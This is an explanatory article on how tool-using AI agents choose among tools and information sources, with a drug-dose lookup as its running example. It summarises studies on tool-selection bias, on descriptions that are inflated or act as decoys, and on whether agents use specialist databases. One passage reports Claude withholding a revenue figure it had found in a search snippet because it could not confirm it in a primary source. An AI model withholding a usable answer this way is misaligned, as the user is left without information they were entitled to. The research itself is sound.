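# How tool-using AI agents choose between information sources and whom they trust

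## What does an AI agent do when it looks something up?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools and reads what they return in a loop until it answers or acts. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a web search, a database query or a calculator. An agent with several tools for fetching information must decide where to look and which results to believe. Each result has a source, which can be a publisher, a website, a database, a person or another model.

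Models need to look things up because their training ends. The information a model can state from training alone is called parametric knowledge, after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this knowledge stays frozen at training time, which leaves a model prone to making things up about later events. Tools are the usual remedy. *InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea from ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with tool calls, through Toolformer, a model that learned when and how to call outside services, to agents that search the web over many steps.

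The example from here on is a user who asks an agent for the maximum daily dose of citalopram, an antidepressant. The agent has three tools: a web search, an official database of US drug labels, and an index of medical papers. A label here is the long document that a manufacturer files about a drug, with its doses, warnings and side effects. In a safety notice, the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2012), put the maximum at 40 mg a day for most patients and 20 mg for people over 60, people with liver impairment and a few other groups.

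### One lookup, step by step

Before the user types anything, a developer has given the model a description of each tool: its name, some explanatory text and a list of parameters. For the label database it might look like this:

```
name:         search_drug_labels
description:  Search official US drug labels. Returns label
              sections such as dosage, warnings and side effects.
parameters:   drug_name (text, required)
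              limit (number, optional)
```

The model sees only this text and the results that come back, not the software in between. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the loop. For citalopram, it goes roughly as follows.

1. The application sends the model the user's question together with the tool descriptions.
2. The model either answers or writes a tool call, which is a short structured request: the name of a tool and the values for its parameters, here "search_drug_labels" and "citalopram".
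3. The application runs the call. The model never runs anything itself.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model reads it and either answers or writes another call.

The loop stops when the model produces an answer or reaches a limit. Du and colleagues, for example, allowed their agents 20 tool calls per question. For some tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, so the developer's application isn't involved in the search.

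Most results reach the model as text in one running conversation, so the dosage section of an official drug label arrives in the same form as a forum post or an error message. The model has to judge how much to trust each one from its words, the name or address attached to it, or what it learned about that name in training.

### What a search returns and what a database returns

A web search takes a query in ordinary language and returns a list of pages. Each result typically has a title, an address and a snippet, a line or two of the page's text. Some tools return more. Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists four fields: the address, the title, the date the site was last updated, and the content itself. OpenAI's web search has three separate actions: searching, opening a page, and finding a passage within a page. An agent that works this way may judge a page by its title and snippet and never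 open it.

A database wants a more exact request. openFDA, the FDA's public interface to its data, holds the drug labels that companies submit. As openFDA's *Query syntax* lays out, a search names a field and a term:

```
search=openfda.generic_name:citalopram
```

In openFDA's documented format, a response begins with information about the query (when the data last changed and how many records matched), followed by the matching records. Each record is a label divided into sections. Some prescription labels contain 20,000 words or more, according to openFDA (2014).

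Search engines and database queries fail in different ways. A search engine returns something for almost any wording, even a vague or misspelled one, but it also returns irrelevant results. A database query can return nothing because the agent entered the brand name, Celexa, in the field for generic names. Even when the query works, the agent has to find the one sentence about maximum dose in a very long document. An index of medical papers falls between the two, and it returns titles and abstracts instead of web pages.

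### How one agent reaches many tools

Developers write many tools for their own applications. An agent can reach tools that other people have built through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and services. MCP has spread quickly, and in July 2026 Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

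Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the protocol into a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user is running. A server is a program that offers tools, such as a drug-label lookup. The host opens one client for each server, the client requests the server's list of tools, and the host gives that list to the model. When the model writes a call, the client passes it to the server and returns the result. Adding a second server gives the model a longer list to choose from.

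By design, a server does not receive the whole conversation. Suppose the user has mentioned being 67. The label server receives only what the model writes into the call, probably just the drug's name, and returns the full dosage section. The model then has to connect the user's age with the line about patients over 60.

The people who offer a tool write its description, so it is closer to an advertisement than to a review. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lists what a tool definition can contain: a name, a display title, a description, icons, the format of inputs and outputs, and notes on how the tool behaves. It has no field for how often the tool's answers have been right. The specification requires applications to treat the notes on behavior as untrusted unless they come from a server the application trusts. A tool's name isn't enough to identify it, since two servers can each offer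 a tool called "search". Glama's *Unofficial FDA MCP Server* describes a tool called "lookup_drug" that gives access to the agency's openFDA data through a program that belongs to someone else.

### Four decisions in one lookup

People often speak of an agent's "choice of source" as if it were a single act. It is at least four:

1. whether to look anything up;
2. which tool to call;
3. which result to open or select;
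4. which claim to accept.

An agent can get any of these right and still go wrong at the next.

According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly when the request draws on established facts. The maximum dose of the drug citalopram fits both descriptions, because it looks like an established fact but has changed. The Hospitalist's *FDA: High-Dose Citalopram Tied to Heart Risks* reported in August 2011 that the label had previously allowed for some patients needing 60 mg a day. A model trained on text from before and after that month may have absorbed both the old and new limits, and an answer from memory carries no date. Searching is cheap, since Anthropic charges $10 per thousand searches, or one cent each, plus the cost of the text that the model then reads.

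If the agent does look up the answer, all three of its tools are candidates, because each can produce a number in milligrams. The model chooses among them largely by their descriptions. The question is about a recommended limit, which is what labels contain, so the label database is the natural pick. In a system with hundreds or thousands of tools, though, the database may not be among the model's options. Blankenstein and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a separate program first retrieves a short list of tools that seem relevant to the question, and the model picks from that list.

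The agent then selects a result. A web search for the dose might turn up the FDA's notice, an article from 2010, a patient forum and a page about escitalopram. Escitalopram is a different but closely related drug whose name is two letters longer, and its maximum is 20 mg a day. That is also the citalopram limit for people over 60, so an agent that opens the wrong page can find a plausible number. Using the official database does not remove this step. Over 155,000 documents in the FDA's label archive are searchable through one of its tools, by FDA's count, and more than one company can file a label for the same generic drug. openFDA's *How to use the API* warns that unless the query requests more, the database returns a single matching record, which means a default setting has made the selection.

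That leaves the claims themselves. Say the agent now has four numbers in front of it:

| Where the number appears | Daily dose | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Current label | 40 mg | The recommended maximum for most adults |
| Current label | 20 mg | The maximum for patients over 60 and some others |
| Web page from before August 2011 | 60 mg | The old upper limit, for some patients |
| Report of clinical trials | 80 mg | The highest dose that researchers gave |

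None of these figures is made up. The trial figure comes from drug information that Medthority reproduces, on side effects among 1,063 patients who took between 10 and 80 mg a day. Even the FDA's evidence against high doses comes from a study in which people took 60 mg. In a 2011 notice, the FDA reported that this dose lengthened the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical cycle, by 18.5 milliseconds, compared with 8.5 at 20 mg. An agent that reads "patients received 60 mg daily" in that study and offers 60 mg as the maximum gives a dangerous answer based on a true sentence. Before accepting a claim, an agent therefore has to judge both whether it is true and whether it answers the question. The only problem with the 60 mg on the old web page is that it is out of date.

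Much of this doesn't appear in the final answer. OpenAI provides a full list of the web addresses a model consulted, separate from the citations in its reply, and this list is often longer than the citations. A reader who sees one citation to the FDA can't tell what else the model read but didn't cite.

The model does not make all four decisions alone. Developers can tell it to search more readily, use an interface that always searches before it answers, or restrict which websites it can use. One example in OpenAI's documentation, for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, allows the FDA, the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and two research databases, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. If an agent with this filter cites the FDA, that is weak evidence about what the model itself prefers, because the developer chose the allowed sources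 in advance.

### Reliability, authority and familiarity

An agent might favor the label database for several reasons, which are easy to confuse. The database might be reliable, meaning that a large share of its claims on this kind of question are true. It might have authority, a recognized standing to settle the question. Or it might just be familiar, because its name, or text like it, appeared many times in the model's training data.

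Authority matters a good deal when the question is about citalopram's maximum recommended dose, because in the United States the approved label sets that limit. A clinic with excellent data on 60 mg doses could show that the limit is too strict, but it could not change the limit. On how citalopram affects the heart, however, the FDA has to rely on measurements like anyone else, and a good enough study could prove it wrong.

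An official name on a source does not automatically give it authority. According to the disclaimer in openFDA's *Drug Labeling Overview*, companies submit the labels, the FDA has not verified the content of the records, and a record may differ from the label the agency approved. The database is probably right about citalopram nearly all the time, but that is a judgment about its reliability, and someone would have to check records against approved labels to confirm it. It is also common for a source to be reliable without having authority. The commercial website Drugs.com has no standing to set a dose, but it is a good source for this question because its page *Citalopram tablets* reproduces a label with revisions from 2023 and gives the same 40 mg and 20 mg limits as the FDA's notice.

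Reliability also depends on the kind of question. The index of medical papers may be the best of the three tools for finding what happened to patients at 60 mg, but the worst for finding the current limit. An agent's source calibration, meaning whether it trusts its sources as far as they deserve, therefore has to be judged separately for each kind of question.

Familiarity is the weakest of these reasons, though it has some practical value. Anthropic publishes standard descriptions for a handful of common tools, such as one for editing files, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with them. The company reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing, which is a sound reason to give Claude the familiar file editor. But familiarity doesn't make a website more reliable about a dose. A model may have seen the old 60 mg limit hundreds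 of times on well-known health pages, even though the current limit is 40 mg.

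## How does an agent pick one tool from a list?

The model can read every description when there are only three tools, as in the citalopram example, but when there are thousands it usually sees only a shortlist made by a separate program called a retriever.

The retriever usually compares meanings. It converts the user's question and each tool description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then shortlists the few tools whose embeddings are closest to the question's. For a question about the maximum dose of citalopram, a tool that "returns label sections such as dosage" should rank high and a currency converter low. But the ranking only measures how well the texts match. A poor tool with a well-worded description can push a good one off the shortlist, so the model can't pick the good one.

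The length of the shortlist also affects whether an agent picks the right tool. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) tested collections of up to 3,251 tools. In the largest, a fixed list of five contained the right tool for 64.7% of questions, so the model could not choose correctly for the rest. Longer lists include the right tool more often, but they also make the choice harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from short lists whose length varied with the question, and 87.1% of the time when it was always given five. The gap was wider, 76.8% against 60.9%, when the right tool was on the list but the retriever had not ranked it first.

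The shortlisted descriptions then go into the prompt, and most of the research on tool preferences concerns how the model chooses among them.

### Choosing among interchangeable tools

Blankenstein and colleagues studied which tool models pick when any tool on the list would work. They took real tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and formed ten groups of five, such as five weather services or five translators. GPT-4 flagged tools that could not do their group's task, and the researchers checked the groups by hand. For each group, they then had GPT-4 write 100 questions that all five tools could answer. Seven models answered each question five times, with the list rotated so that every tool came first once. Each model therefore made 500 choices per group in each of the experiment's three runs.

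Their standard is an even split: with five interchangeable tools, each should get 20% of the picks. To measure how far a model departs from that, they use the total variation distance,

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i-\frac{1}{K}\right|$$

where K is the number of tools and P_i is the share of picks that tool i receives.

Suppose five tools all look up drug labels, and a model picks them 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the time. An even split would give each tool 20%, so the gaps are 40, 0, 10, 15 and 15 points. They add up to 80, and half of that gives a score of 0.40, meaning 40% of the picks would have to go to a different tool to make the split even. The formula halves the sum because moving a pick from an overused tool to an underused one narrows both tools' gaps. With five tools, the score ranges from 0 for an even split to 0.8 for a model that always picks the same tool.

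The researchers computed this score once for the tools and once for the positions on the list. Rotating the list separates the two effects. A model that always picks the first tool listed spreads its picks evenly over the tools, so it scores 0 for tool preference and 0.8 for position. A model that always picks the same tool scores 0.8 for tool preference and 0 for position. The combined score is the average of the two.

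| Model | Tool preference | Position bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |

A combined score of 0.377 is high, because a model that always chose the same tool or always chose the first slot would score only 0.40. The models also differ in ways the average doesn't show. Qwen3 235B has the best combined score because list order affects it little, but it prefers particular tools as strongly as GPT-4.1 mini does. DeepSeek has the weakest tool preferences and the strongest position bias. This fits a pattern the researchers saw across groups, in which models relied more on list order when no tool stood out.

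Five of the seven models (all except GPT-3.5-turbo and ToolLLaMA) tended to favor the same tools. Among the tools for geocoding, which turns addresses into map coordinates, every model concentrated on one, and some tools were picked ten times as often as others. More random output helped only a little. Raising GPT-3.5-turbo's temperature, which controls randomness, from 0 to 2 lowered the combined score from about 0.35 to 0.285. Rewording the instructions changed which tools the model favored but did not make the split even.

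### What tips the choice

Blankenstein and colleagues first looked for features that popular tools share. The best predictor was how closely a tool's description matched the questions in meaning, which is also what the retriever searches for, but it was not a strong predictor. All seven of their features together, including description length, age and number of parameters, explained about 14% of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's choices and 39% in ToolLLaMA's.

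They then scrambled parts of the listings by replacing them with random text. For Gemini, scrambling the descriptions and the explanations of the parameters shifted about 45% of the picks. Scrambling only the favorite tool's description shifted 42%, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted 34%. Scrambling names had a smaller and less consistent effect. Gemini's picks became more concentrated when the descriptions and parameter explanations were scrambled. Something other than the readable text was also influencing its choices, but the experiment didn't identify what.

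Exposure to a tool during training can make an agent more likely to pick it. In one experiment, researchers further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens (word fragments) of text that kept mentioning one tool for identifying languages. The share of times the model picked that tool rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, with nearly all of the increase in the first third of the training. The tool itself hadn't changed, so the increase came from familiarity alone. But 12.8% is still below the 20% that an even split would give, and the experiment doesn't show that exposure is the main cause of an agent's preferences.

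Providers can rewrite their tools' descriptions more easily than they can change what a model has read. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, tested a series of edits and found that some made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use a tool more than ten times as often as they did with its original description. They also compared edited descriptions with each other and extended the comparison to 17 models.

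*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested separately how praise and useful information in a tool's listing affect a model's choice. In each trial, a model chose between two listings with the same core description, one of which had extra text. Adding four kinds of praise, including "world-class" and a claim of popularity with developers, raised a tool's share of picks by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. Adding a checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised it about as much as adding a single superlative. In a looser exploratory test, all five models favored the listing with sales language, Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least.

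This is compatible with Blankenstein and colleagues' finding that the number of promotional words in a tool's description hardly predicted the tool's popularity, though the two results seem to conflict. Their 50 real tools differed in many ways at once, which can hide the effect of a few adjectives, while Wang's pairs differed only in the part under test. The controlled pairs are therefore better evidence of whether praise works.

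A tool's parameters also affect whether a model picks it, although they are meant to tell the model how to call a tool it has already chosen. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) collected 169 listings for tools named "send_email" and found 78 different sets of parameters. They then changed one part of a listing at a time and tested five models from 2026: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. Changing the parameters affected the models' choices more than changing the name or description did. Renaming the recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of choices against an otherwise identical rival to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it "receiver" left the share between 35% and 51%.

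That inference looks reasonable, because the requests gave an email address and a field called "recipient_id" suggests that the tool needs some other identifier. Adding the same explanation of the field to both tools removed the effect. Blankenstein and colleagues had found parameters to be the least important part of a listing, but they scrambled only the text explaining the parameters, whereas Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure.

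### First on the list

Position bias, the tendency to choose an item because of its place in a list, is strongest when the model has little other information to base its choice on. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, placing an order, the two tools differed only in the name of the tool or its server, and all five models picked the first one in 92% to 100% of trials. When Wang gave GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini two identical listings, both models picked the first more often than the second, by 72 percentage points.

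The direction of position bias can vary even within one model. In Wang's exploratory study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. In the order-placing task, it picked the first tool every time unless the parameters differed. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, which evidently can reverse the bias. A developer who has measured position bias in one application can't assume it will be the same in another.

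A real difference between tools usually matters more than their order in the list. Li and colleagues gave one email tool an extra field for copying in a second person. The models mostly took whichever tool came first when the request didn't mention a copy, but when it did, all five models picked the tool with the extra field in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

These results show the same kinds of preference in newer models. This matters because later models have replaced all seven that Blankenstein and colleagues tested, and GPT-3.5-turbo and ToolLLaMA were old even then. It is less clear how much position and praise matter to the strongest current models when they have time to reason, because Li and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and Wang's main experiments used two small models.

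### When an even split is the wrong standard

If five tools are equivalent, the model's choice among them doesn't affect the user. It does affect the providers, because many of them charge per call, and those picked less often lose revenue. Blankenstein and colleagues point out that a tool picked ten times as often can expect ten times the revenue. An even split therefore makes sense as a standard of fairness between providers.

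An even split makes much less sense as a standard for finding the truth. Suppose one drug-label tool is right 98% of the time and four others are right 80% of the time. A model that splits its picks evenly gets a correct answer 83.6% of the time. A model that always picks the best tool gets 98%, but its tool-preference score is 0.8, the worst possible. Blankenstein and colleagues define bias as favoring tools for reasons unrelated to their usefulness, so they wouldn't call this bias, but their score doesn't separate the two cases. The score relies entirely on the tools being equivalent, and they checked whether each tool could do the task, so the tools could still have differed in accuracy or speed. One of their weather services may even have been harder to use than the rest. It still got fewer calls after they switched to choosing at random among suitable tools, and they suggest that the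 model had trouble calling it correctly.

So a lopsided split is best read as a warning that a model swayed by list order or praise when tools are equal might also be swayed when they are unequal, which would hurt the user. Wang tested this with pairs in which the praised tool could not do the job. When that tool was for the wrong region or language, the praise never led GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini to pick it. But when its numerical limit was too low for the task, nano picked it 51% of the time, against 16% without the praise, and mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%.

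The worst cases involved arithmetic. For a 300 MB file, nano had to choose between a tool with a limit of 5 MB and one with a limit of 2 GB. When the 5 MB tool was praised, nano chose it 80% of the time. In 68% of trials of a web search task that needed 15 sources, it chose a praised tool that returned only five results. These figures come from a handful of applications, and Wang separated numeric limits from the others only after seeing the data. Still, it is plausible that a model notices an obvious mismatch but may not do the arithmetic needed to find a less obvious one.

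### Decoy tools

A wrong pick can have many causes, and an accuracy score doesn't show which one was responsible. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks, planting decoys among the real tools. Each decoy had one defect, so an agent that called it had overlooked that defect. For each type of decoy, the table shows the share of tasks containing one in which the agent called it. It gives the average for six commercial models and the figure for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

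| Decoy | Defect | Six commercial models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | Boasts of power the task does not need | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login that the description omits | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| Granularity trap | Works only for one fixed case, such as one city | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Semantic decoy | Returns old stored data, as the description states | 2.1% | 14.4% |
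| Temporal decoy | Carries an outdated date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Parameter trap | Requires a key the agent does not have | 0.8% | 24.5% |

When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called "advanced_convert_units", whose description promised research-grade accuracy, instead of the ordinary unit converter. Claude Opus 4.8, the model most resistant to these decoys, made the same kind of mistake at least once, choosing "advanced_news_search" over plain news search for a story about a company's earnings. On average, decoys made up 1% of Opus 4.8's calls per task, 18% of GPT-5.2's, 31% of GPT-4.1's and 38% of Llama's. More expensive models were not always more resistant, as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than the pricier Gemini 2.5 Pro.

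The commercial models rarely called a decoy when the listing revealed its defect, and they did worst on the two types where it didn't. If a listing omits a login requirement, the model can't see it until the call fails, though a name like "private_read_file" offers a hint. An inflated claim looks the same as an honest one. Anand and Chattaraj treat the capability mirage as a failure to question such claims, which is fair for a unit conversion that needs no special precision. For a harder task, though, picking the tool described as more accurate would be sensible if the description were true, and the model usually can't check. The results suggest that good models read descriptions carefully, so false descriptions can mislead them.

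An agent can still complete a task after first calling the wrong tool. It succeeded in 52% of runs when it noticed the mistake and switched to a correct tool, compared with 16% when it didn't switch. The tool results were made up, so these rates measure whether the agent completed the steps of the task, not whether its facts were right.

If the problem is missing information in tool descriptions, adding it should help. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested this for access rights. Qwen3.5-397B picked tools with broader access than the task required 38.4% of the time. That rate fell by 19.3 points when the descriptions stated each tool's access level and cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had little room to improve because its rate started at 1.5%. Descriptions could also state a tool's accuracy, but someone independent of the provider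 would have to measure it first.

### What carries over from earlier calls

In a long session, an agent can also use the results of its earlier calls as evidence. Those results could correct a misleading tool description, or they could lead the agent to keep choosing the same tools out of habit.

*Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, introduces a benchmark called TBMT. It reports that a model that has chosen a tool once is more likely to choose it again, even after other exchanges in between, and that this can lead to wrong picks. Reuse is often sensible, since a tool that has just worked will probably work again. But an agent that had just used web search for the history of citalopram might also use it for the maximum dose, when the label database would be better.

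*AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2025) uses a similar-sounding term, "tool usage inertia", for a different pattern, in which an agent calls different tools in predictable sequences. Jia and Li recorded 6,014 calls by an agent in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. When the previous calls were unknown, the next one was about as hard to guess as a choice among 11 equally likely tools (an entropy of 3.50 bits). Knowing the last two calls reduced that to about four tools (1.93 bits). For example, after "go_to", the agent called "look_around" 88.7% of the time.

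Looking around after entering a room is a good way to do the task, so this kind of predictability isn't evidence of bias. Jia and Li's system uses it to run the likely next call without querying the model, which lowers costs by up to 30%. To show that a habit is harmful, an experiment has to make the habitual tool worse than another one and test whether the agent still chooses it.

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, did this. The agents had three groups of scheduling tools that did the same job under different names, and only one group was reliable at a time. The reliable group changed after turn 15 and could change again after turn 40, with no announcement and no change to the descriptions. The only clue was that some calls now failed. The hardest case came when the third group, which had never been reliable before, became the right one:

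| Model | Turns completed | Calls that went to the reliable group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 40% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 60% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 completed the most turns by calling several groups at once, so it usually reached the reliable one without settling on it. DeepSeek tended to stay with whichever group it had picked early in the session, so it did very well or very badly depending on whether that group was reliable.

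Ye's agents got a failure message when they used the wrong tool, but an agent looking up a fact often doesn't. If a web search returns the old 60 mg limit for citalopram, the agent sees a successful call and has one more reason to use web search next time. Calling several tools at once, as GPT-5.5 did, would also turn up the 40 mg limit, but the agent would then have to decide which number to believe.

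## Do agents use specialist databases when a question calls for them?

An agent looking up the maximum dose of citalopram can query the drug-label database, search the web or answer from memory. The database is the most authoritative, but the other two are easier to use. There is little direct evidence for the common worry that agents choose the easier options. In the tests that come closest to measuring this, agents with a clearly labeled database used it, and many of their remaining mistakes came from querying it badly.

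### What InfoMosaic-Bench measures

InfoMosaic-Bench, by Du and colleagues, seems to be the most relevant benchmark. It has 621 questions and 77 tools in areas such as medicine, finance and maps. The researchers first gave 14 models only web search, then gave two of them, GPT-5 and GLM-4.5, specialist tools.

A typical finance question asks for a technology company based in Austin, Texas, that made a profit in the first quarter of 2025, lost money in the second on revenue of $70 million to $80 million, and met two conditions on its share price. Only one company fits all of these clues, although many fit each one.

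Du and colleagues used two AI systems to create questions that call for specialist tools. One queried the tools and wrote a question from the results. The other, which had only web search, then tried to answer it. If it succeeded, or if one clue gave the answer away, the clues were considered too easy and rewritten. This was repeated until web search failed.

GPT-5 scored 38.2% with web search alone. This is low partly because the questions were filtered to keep only those that web search was supposed to fail on, so the score doesn't show how well web search handles the questions people usually ask. The score is still higher than expected after such filtering, which evidently let through many questions that web search could solve on a second attempt.

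With specialist tools, GPT-5 scored 38.6%, almost the same, but the average hides large changes in both directions:

| Area | Questions | GPT-5, web search only | GPT-5, specialist tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | 135 | 32.6% | 40.0% |
| Video | 100 | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| Web | 100 | 29.0% | 32.0% |
| Medicine and biology | 83 | 53.1% | 43.4% |
| Finance | 100 | 41.0% | 30.0% |
| Several areas at once | 103 | 41.7% | 39.8% |

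The gains on maps and video make sense, because few web pages list the distance between two addresses or the exact length of a video. The losses are harder to interpret. The drop in medicine is eight questions, and GLM-4.5 gained six in the same area. In the "web" row, the specialist tools are only a web search and a page reader, yet GPT-5 gained three points and GLM-4.5 lost four, so differences of a few points probably mean little. The finance drop is larger, although the paper's table labels it as 9 points when the scores it lists differ by 11.

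Du and colleagues also sorted the tool calls into four groups: usage errors, where the agent called a tool incorrectly; selection errors, where it picked the wrong tool; unhelpful results, where the call worked but returned nothing useful; and useful results. Most results were unhelpful. Usage errors were more common in medicine and the mixed questions, where the tools take more parameters. Selection errors were more common in finance and the mixed questions, which have the most tools. Together, these errors accounted for 22.4% of failures. On map questions, agents most often went wrong in their first broad search, using keywords that were too specific or too vague.

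The single-area tests measure how well agents use specialist tools, not whether they prefer the web. The specialist tools replaced general web search in those tests, so an agent that did badly on finance couldn't have used web search instead. Only the mixed questions offered every tool at once. GPT-5 got two fewer of those 103 questions right, but its score doesn't show which tools it chose, so it isn't evidence of a preference for the web either.

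### When web search and a database are both available

A direct test of preference would give an agent web search and a specialist database, either of which could answer the question, with the database known to be more accurate. The test would record where the agent looked and which answer it accepted. No experiment described here does all of this, but two finance benchmarks come close.

In the first, *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked for 500 specific figures, such as a company's inventories at the end of a given year. Some agents had only web search. Others had web search plus three tools for a database run by Daloopa, a financial data company. The table shows results with extended reasoning switched on:

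| Model | Web search only | Web search and database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% |

Claude could hardly have reached 90.8% without using the database for most questions. In the call records for runs with extended reasoning off, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.03 calls per question to the tool that lists a company's available figures, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 1.78. The agents may still have skipped the database on some questions, but these averages show that they clearly weren't neglecting it.

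This was an easy choice, though, because the database always held the answer. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa and took both the questions and the answers from its database. In ordinary use, an agent often has to guess whether a database covers its question.

Claude scored low with web search alone for two reasons. Its search tool returned only snippets, while those of GPT-5.2 and Gemini could open whole pages. Claude also gave up on 55% of the questions after finding relevant information, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2 and under 1% for Gemini. Neither reason is a preference for low-quality sources. In one case, a snippet contained the revenue figure the user wanted, but Claude declined to give it because it could not confirm the number in a primary source. Claude trusted an ordinary web result too little there, at least given that the alternative was no answer.

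When Claude had the database, its most common mistake was asking for the wrong period, which caused 29 of its 46 errors. Daloopa labels the financial year from April 2022 to March 2023 as 2022, but many companies call it 2023, and the tool descriptions didn't explain the difference. An agent could therefore copy a number correctly from the right source but for the wrong year.

The choice of source is less obvious in the second benchmark. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 220 research questions written by finance professionals. Nine models had the same six tools, including search tools for the web and for EDGAR, the database where US companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prompt described SEC filings as the most authoritative source of financial data.

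Web search still made up 24% to 45% of their tool calls, and EDGAR search only 4.5% to 13.4%. This looks like a strong preference for the web, but the shares are misleading because some models make far more calls than others. Multiplying each share by the model's average number of calls gives a rough count of searches per question:

| Model | Web searches | EDGAR searches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
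| Claude Fable 5 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 49.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 20.7 | 2.2 | 46.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 7.2 | 1.3 | 46.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7.7 | 2.7 | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 45.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 43.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 42.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.6 | 1.8 | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 2.2 | 30.5% |

On average, each model searched EDGAR about one to three times per question. GPT 5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro searched it equally often, although these searches made up 4.7% of one model's calls and 13.4% of the other's.

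Agents also had good reasons to search the web. Only 39% of the grading criteria relied on SEC filings, and the rest relied on other sources, such as earnings calls, market prices and news. A web search can also lead to a filing on the SEC's own site. About 27% of the pages Fable 5 tried to open were on sites that hadn't appeared in its search results, and the SEC's site was among those that models reached this way. These attempts failed more often than ones based on search results, partly because models made up addresses. Zhang and colleagues therefore show that agents search the web more than EDGAR, but not that they choose the web when EDGAR would be better.

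More EDGAR searches were not associated with higher scores. The benchmark comes from the company Samaya, whose own system ranks first, but that has little bearing on how the other models divided their calls.

Agents also sought out specialist sources in two other papers. In *Self-Driving Datasets* (2026), agents had to compile biomedical datasets, for example on which compounds cross from the blood into the brain. GPT-5.4 Pro completed four of the five tasks by finding and reformatting existing databases. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents could call on specialist AI models, such as one for astronomy. They still found the right model when several irrelevant ones were available, though some opened documentation for wrong models with similar names.

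Agents can also look for a specialist tool when they don't need one. *Dynamic ReAct* (2025), which describes a system for finding tools in large collections, reports that the agent searched for specialist tools to make a table or search the web. Keeping a general table maker and a web search tool permanently in the agent's tool list fixed this.

### Why an agent may turn back to the web

Whether agents use an authoritative source depends partly on how easy it is to use. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) studied agents answering questions about 1,056 businesses, each of which is the obvious authority on its own prices and opening hours. When a company's website was easy for agents to use, 78% of the finished answer came from the company's own pages and 12% from web search. When it wasn't, those shares were 58% and 25%. The average number of web searches rose steadily from 1.8 for the most accessible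 sites to 4.5 for the least accessible.

This is a correlation, and companies with awkward websites may also publish less. But the pattern fits the simple explanation that agents try the official source first and search elsewhere for whatever they can't get from it. The choice of agent mattered even more. On accessible sites, OpenClaw averaged 6.9 web searches and Claude Code averaged 0.1, so it makes little sense to generalize about how much agents rely on web search.

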